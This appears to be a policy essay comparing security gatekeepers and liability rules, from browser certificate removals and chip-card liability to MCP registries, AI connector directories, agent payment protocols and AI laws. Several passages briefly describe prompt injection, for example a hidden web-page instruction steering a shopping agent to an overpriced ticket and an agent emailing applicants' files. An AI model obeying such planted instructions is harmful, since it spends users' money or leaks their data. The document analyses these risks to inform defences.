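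In 2024 Google acted against Entrust after what Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes as six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) blames a misread requirement and says trying to fix the problem caused further errors unrelated to security.

Website owners who had done nothing wrong bore much of the burden of these removals. Some of Symantec's customers had to replace their certificates twice. Google made the Entrust removal easier by rejecting only certificates issued after a cut-off date in November 2024, so most website owners could switch to another authority when their certificates expired. Mozilla could not have allowed DigiNotar's customers the same delay, because attackers were already using the false certificates.

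AI products have gatekeepers too. The table draws on the Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* and *SDK Tiers*, Anthropic's guide to its connector labels, and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*.

| Gatekeeper | What it checks | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Whether the publisher controls the name it uses | Maintainers remove malware, spam and broken servers, but not servers with security vulnerabilities |
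| Anthropic's directory for Claude | Compliance with its policy, by automatic scan; for "Verified" connectors, also whether each tool works | The connector can lose its listing, but users can still add it by its web address |
| OpenAI's directory for ChatGPT | The developer's identity, and whether tools work and match their descriptions | OpenAI may reject or remove the product |
| MCP's conformance tests | Whether the official software libraries exchange messages correctly | The library can drop to a lower tier |

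The MCP Registry is the weakest of these. Its maintainers tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and rely largely on other registries to examine the software more closely. If those registries assumed that the official one had already done this, nobody would check the software closely. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) warns that users may take a listing as proof of vetting.

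Other registries have had similar weaknesses. For *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six public registries. Some registries did not keep checking whether a developer still controlled the address in a listing, so a stranger could take over an abandoned address and reach anyone who trusted the old name. Li and Gao also found exploitable vulnerabilities in 833 of the servers they examined more closely.

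The two company directories are stricter. Anthropic bans hidden instructions in connectors and reviews listings both before and after admission. OpenAI requires developers to label tools that can do something irreversible, such as sending certain emails, so that the AI application can apply safeguards. But Anthropic warns that its "Verified" label is not a security audit and that a developer can change a connector's tools after the review, so the hospital could still lose the applicants' files even if it chose a verified mailbox connector.

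MCP's conformance tests leave out the approval step. Model Context Protocol's *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs* limits tests for new features to behaviour that another program can observe, and no other program can observe whether a recruiter saw a request for approval. The maintainers of the official libraries also run the tests themselves. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that the PHP library passed only 10 of 50 client tests in an August 2026 audit, with nearly all the failures in authorisation. It remained an official library in the lowest tier, which has no minimum score. The lack of a minimum is fair to volunteers who openly list what doesn't work yet, but a builder has to check a library's tier before relying on it.

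Browser makers also have better evidence. Certificate authorities undergo yearly audits, and the Chrome team expects their certificates to appear in public logs, where anyone can look for mistakes. The case against Symantec began with a post to a public discussion group. A connector, however, may misbehave inside a customer's private mailbox, where no outsider can see it.

*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) proposes a partial remedy. A gateway would check each tool call against a written policy inside a protected area of a computer chip, then sign a record that outsiders could verify without trusting the operator. The software is a developer preview. The signed record would prove which policy the gateway applied to the hospital's email, but not that the policy was good.

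### Moving the loss

In the United States, the bank that issued a card used to pay for most counterfeit fraud in shops. Criminals copied the data on a card's magnetic stripe onto another card. Chips are much harder to copy, but shops had little reason to buy terminals that could read them.

On 1 October 2015, the card networks changed who bore the loss from counterfeit cards, without requiring anyone to buy a chip terminal. If a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card in a shop that could read only the stripe, the shop now bore the loss, as the payments news site PYMNTS explains. If the shop had a chip terminal but the bank had not put a chip on the card, the bank still paid.

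Suppose a terminal costs a shop $600 a year and would prevent $2,000 of fraud. Under the old rule, the shop would have spent $600 to save the banks $2,000, but under the new rule the $2,000 saving goes to the shop. The networks could impose the change because they had contracts with the banks on both sides of every payment.

Counterfeit fraud then fell sharply. Visa (2019) reported that between the quarter ending in September 2015 and the first quarter of 2019, losses from counterfeit cards fell by 87% at merchants that had completed the upgrade and by 62% at all merchants. The number of merchant locations that accepted chip cards rose from 392,000 to 3.7 million. Counterfeit fraud at upgraded merchants was already 47% lower in May 2016 than a year before, according to Visa figures cited in ABA Banking Journal's *Visa* (2016).

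Visa had no control group, and banks were issuing many more chip cards over the same period, so the new rule may not explain all of the improvement. Some criminals also moved online, where the chip does not help. The Federal Reserve estimated in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) that in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

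The change also penalised some shops for delays outside their control. According to *Americans Have Had Chip Cards for a Year*, four out of five merchants had not turned on their chip readers in March 2016, mainly because banks had to certify the equipment first and had a backlog. Some merchants sued, saying their fraud bills had soared while they waited. In July, Visa temporarily stopped banks from charging merchants for counterfeit fraud under $25.

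Payment companies are now working out who should pay when an AI agent buys the wrong thing. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates signed records of what the user allowed. Suppose a shopper asks an agent for a refundable flight under €300. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that, in the original design, an "Intent Mandate" records these limits and a "Cart Mandate" confirms the purchase if the shopper approved it or the agent stayed within the limits. AP2's later *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes linked purchase and payment records that the parties can use as evidence in a dispute.

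If the agent bought a non-refundable ticket, the records would show the mistake. They would help less if a hidden instruction on a web page steered the agent to an overpriced €295 ticket, because the purchase would still be within the shopper's limits.

AP2 also leaves the decision about who pays to others. According to its design principles, it is meant to provide evidence that helps payment networks establish liability. PayPal wants accountability to rest with real-world parties "such as the user, merchant or the issuer", and not the agent. These examples leave out the company that built the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay try to verify agents' identities, according to Justt's *The Chargeback Liability Gap*. This should help a merchant tell a genuine shopping agent from an impostor, but a genuine agent can still buy the wrong ticket. In *Agentic commerce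 liability is still being written*, Suresh, who leads this work at the payment processor Worldpay, says that who bears the loss in a dispute remains largely undecided.

For now, the merchant will often be the party answerable for a purchase made by a shopper's AI agent. US credit card rules let consumers dispute purchases that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) warns that shoppers who simply dislike their agent's choice have an incentive to claim one of these grounds, and that the merchant bears the loss in practice. Large merchants can shift this risk to the agent's platform by contract, but small ones are less likely to have the bargaining power.

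The AI industry has therefore copied the record-keeping but not the rule that made the 2015 change work. A shop could avoid counterfeit losses by buying a terminal, but a merchant cannot fix someone else's agent. The networks could come closer to the 2015 rule by charging a disputed purchase to the agent's platform if the platform supplied no signed record, and to the merchant if the merchant ignored one.

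### A written table of duties

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to companies that handle card data. A council founded by the card networks maintains it, and the networks enforce it through their contracts. A shop that pays a supplier to run its checkout page must get a written agreement in which the supplier accepts responsibility for the card data it handles. The shop must also check the supplier's compliance at least once a year and record which requirements belong to the supplier, which to the shop and which to both. The supplier must provide the same information on request.

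This makes it harder for two companies to each record a task as the other's responsibility, as they can under ISO/IEC 42001. But companies don't always keep doing the required work between checks. In its *2020 Payment Security Report*, Verizon found that only 27.9% of organisations had maintained full compliance with PCI DSS in 2019, down from 55.4% in 2016.

Cloud providers publish similar tables, which generally make the customer responsible for user accounts. Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies, also left login security to its customers.

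In 2024 criminals logged in to Snowflake customers' accounts with passwords that malware had stolen, sometimes years earlier. The accounts they entered did not have multi-factor login, which requires something more than a password, such as a code from the user's phone. The security firm Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that might have been exposed. The criminals stole AT&T's records of calls and texts for nearly all its mobile customers.

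The division of duties was clear, and Snowflake could correctly say that its customers were responsible for their passwords. But its product made that duty hard to perform, because multi-factor login was off by default, users had to enrol themselves, and administrators could not simply require it for everyone.

Snowflake then changed the product. In July 2024 it let administrators require multi-factor login. From October it made this requirement the default for human users in new accounts, and in December it announced a plan to phase out logins that need only a password. Snowflake could have taken these steps before the thefts without changing its table of duties. An application builder is in a similar position if its contract makes the hospital responsible for approving emails but it ships the software with the approval step switched off.

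For AI, the most detailed table is probably the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. The first version, published in July 2025, has 243 controls in 18 areas. For each control, it shows whether responsibility lies with cloud providers, model makers, platforms that connect models to other services, application builders or customers. Companies can publish their own assessments in the Alliance's public register.

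Before the agent went live, the hospital could find unassigned duties with little effort by asking all its suppliers to complete the matrix and then looking for controls that nobody had claimed. But a supplier could refuse, because there is no card network to enforce the matrix by cutting it off. The hospital would also still need to test whether the builder had left the approval step on, because a completed matrix would not show this.

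### A statute that names a party

Since 29 April 2024, British law has banned the universal factory passwords that let Mirai spread. Each consumer device that can connect to the Internet must have its own password or let the user choose one. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting security problems and state how long they will provide security updates. Importers and shops have duties too, and fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

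The ban removed the price advantage of brands that used one password for every device, because every brand that sells in Britain now has to comply. The rule is also easy to check, since an inspector can buy two cameras and compare their passwords. No such simple test exists for an agent's resistance to prompt injection, but an inspector could check whether the agent's approval step is on by default.

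The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected hardware sold in the EU. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, sell products with secure default settings, check the components they use and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

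This would give the connector company a clearer role than ETSI's AI standard does. If the company sells a program that runs on the hospital's computers, it is a manufacturer with security duties of its own. A purely online service is generally outside the Act unless it forms part of a product. It is unclear whether an email tool without an approval step has an insecure default, because it may send exactly what an authorised program tells it to send.

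Several US states have passed laws that put duties on the model maker. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It generally gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028.

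The Illinois audits deal with unchecked duties, because a developer will no longer be the only judge of its own compliance. California makes a developer's published promises enforceable, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But these laws do little to divide work between companies. California defines catastrophic risk in terms of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so the leak of a few job applications is far below the threshold.

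### Market power and small developers

A gatekeeper that can exclude dangerous products can also exclude competitors. In the comments on Mozilla's DigiNotar announcement, one reader called Mozilla "Judge, Jury and Executioner" and pointed to the innocent customers it had harmed. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place on the list, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser.

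His reply works less well for Google, because a website owner cannot choose which browser visitors use, and Chrome is the most popular. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it competes with the companies it can exclude. In 2025 Chrome decided to stop trusting new certificates from Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom. According to Focus Taiwan, Chunghwa said it had already corrected its practices, and a government official insisted the dispute was not about cybersecurity. DIGITIMES notes that Chrome may remove an authority for repeated procedural failures even without a direct technical vulnerability.

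This power has some limits. Google publishes its reasons, and companies can set Chrome on their own computers to keep trusting an excluded authority. Other browser makers decide for themselves, and Focus Taiwan reported that Chrome's decision did not affect Safari and Edge users. Waiting for proof of an attack before excluding an authority would be safer for the authorities but worse for everyone else, because an authority with poor procedures may not notice that it has issued a false certificate.

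AI directories raise the same concern. OpenAI requires plugins to do something its own products don't. This may keep the directory tidy, but it has little to do with safety and could disadvantage a developer whose idea OpenAI later builds into ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Partnership FAQ* promises free listing and the same review process for everyone. Anthropic's users can also add unlisted connectors, which protects small developers but lets users bypass the review. If an organisation's administrators made that choice, as they can with Chrome on company computers, the market would stay open and each recruiter would not have to judge a connector's security.

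Under Siddique's proposal, anyone could produce the signed records, but he expects a commercial authority to vouch for them at scale. He concedes that this would bring back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid.

Small and open-source developers may also struggle with paperwork that a large company can handle. The Cyber Resilience Act does not treat volunteers as manufacturers if they publish software outside commercial activity. It also sets lighter duties for "open-source stewards", organisations such as foundations that provide sustained support for software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some serious problems, but they do not face fines. The Linux Foundation, which houses MCP, appears to be a steward under this definition.

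A company that builds free software into a paid product has to check that software and is responsible for the product's security. This puts most of the cost on the company that earns money from the software. Manufacturers could still overwhelm volunteers with questionnaires, but the Act also requires them to report any vulnerability they find in a component to whoever maintains it, and to share any fix they have written.

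The state laws protect small developers by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exempts university laboratories and most start-ups from those duties, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a model as capable as a larger company's, publish it for anyone to download and avoid the strictest rules.
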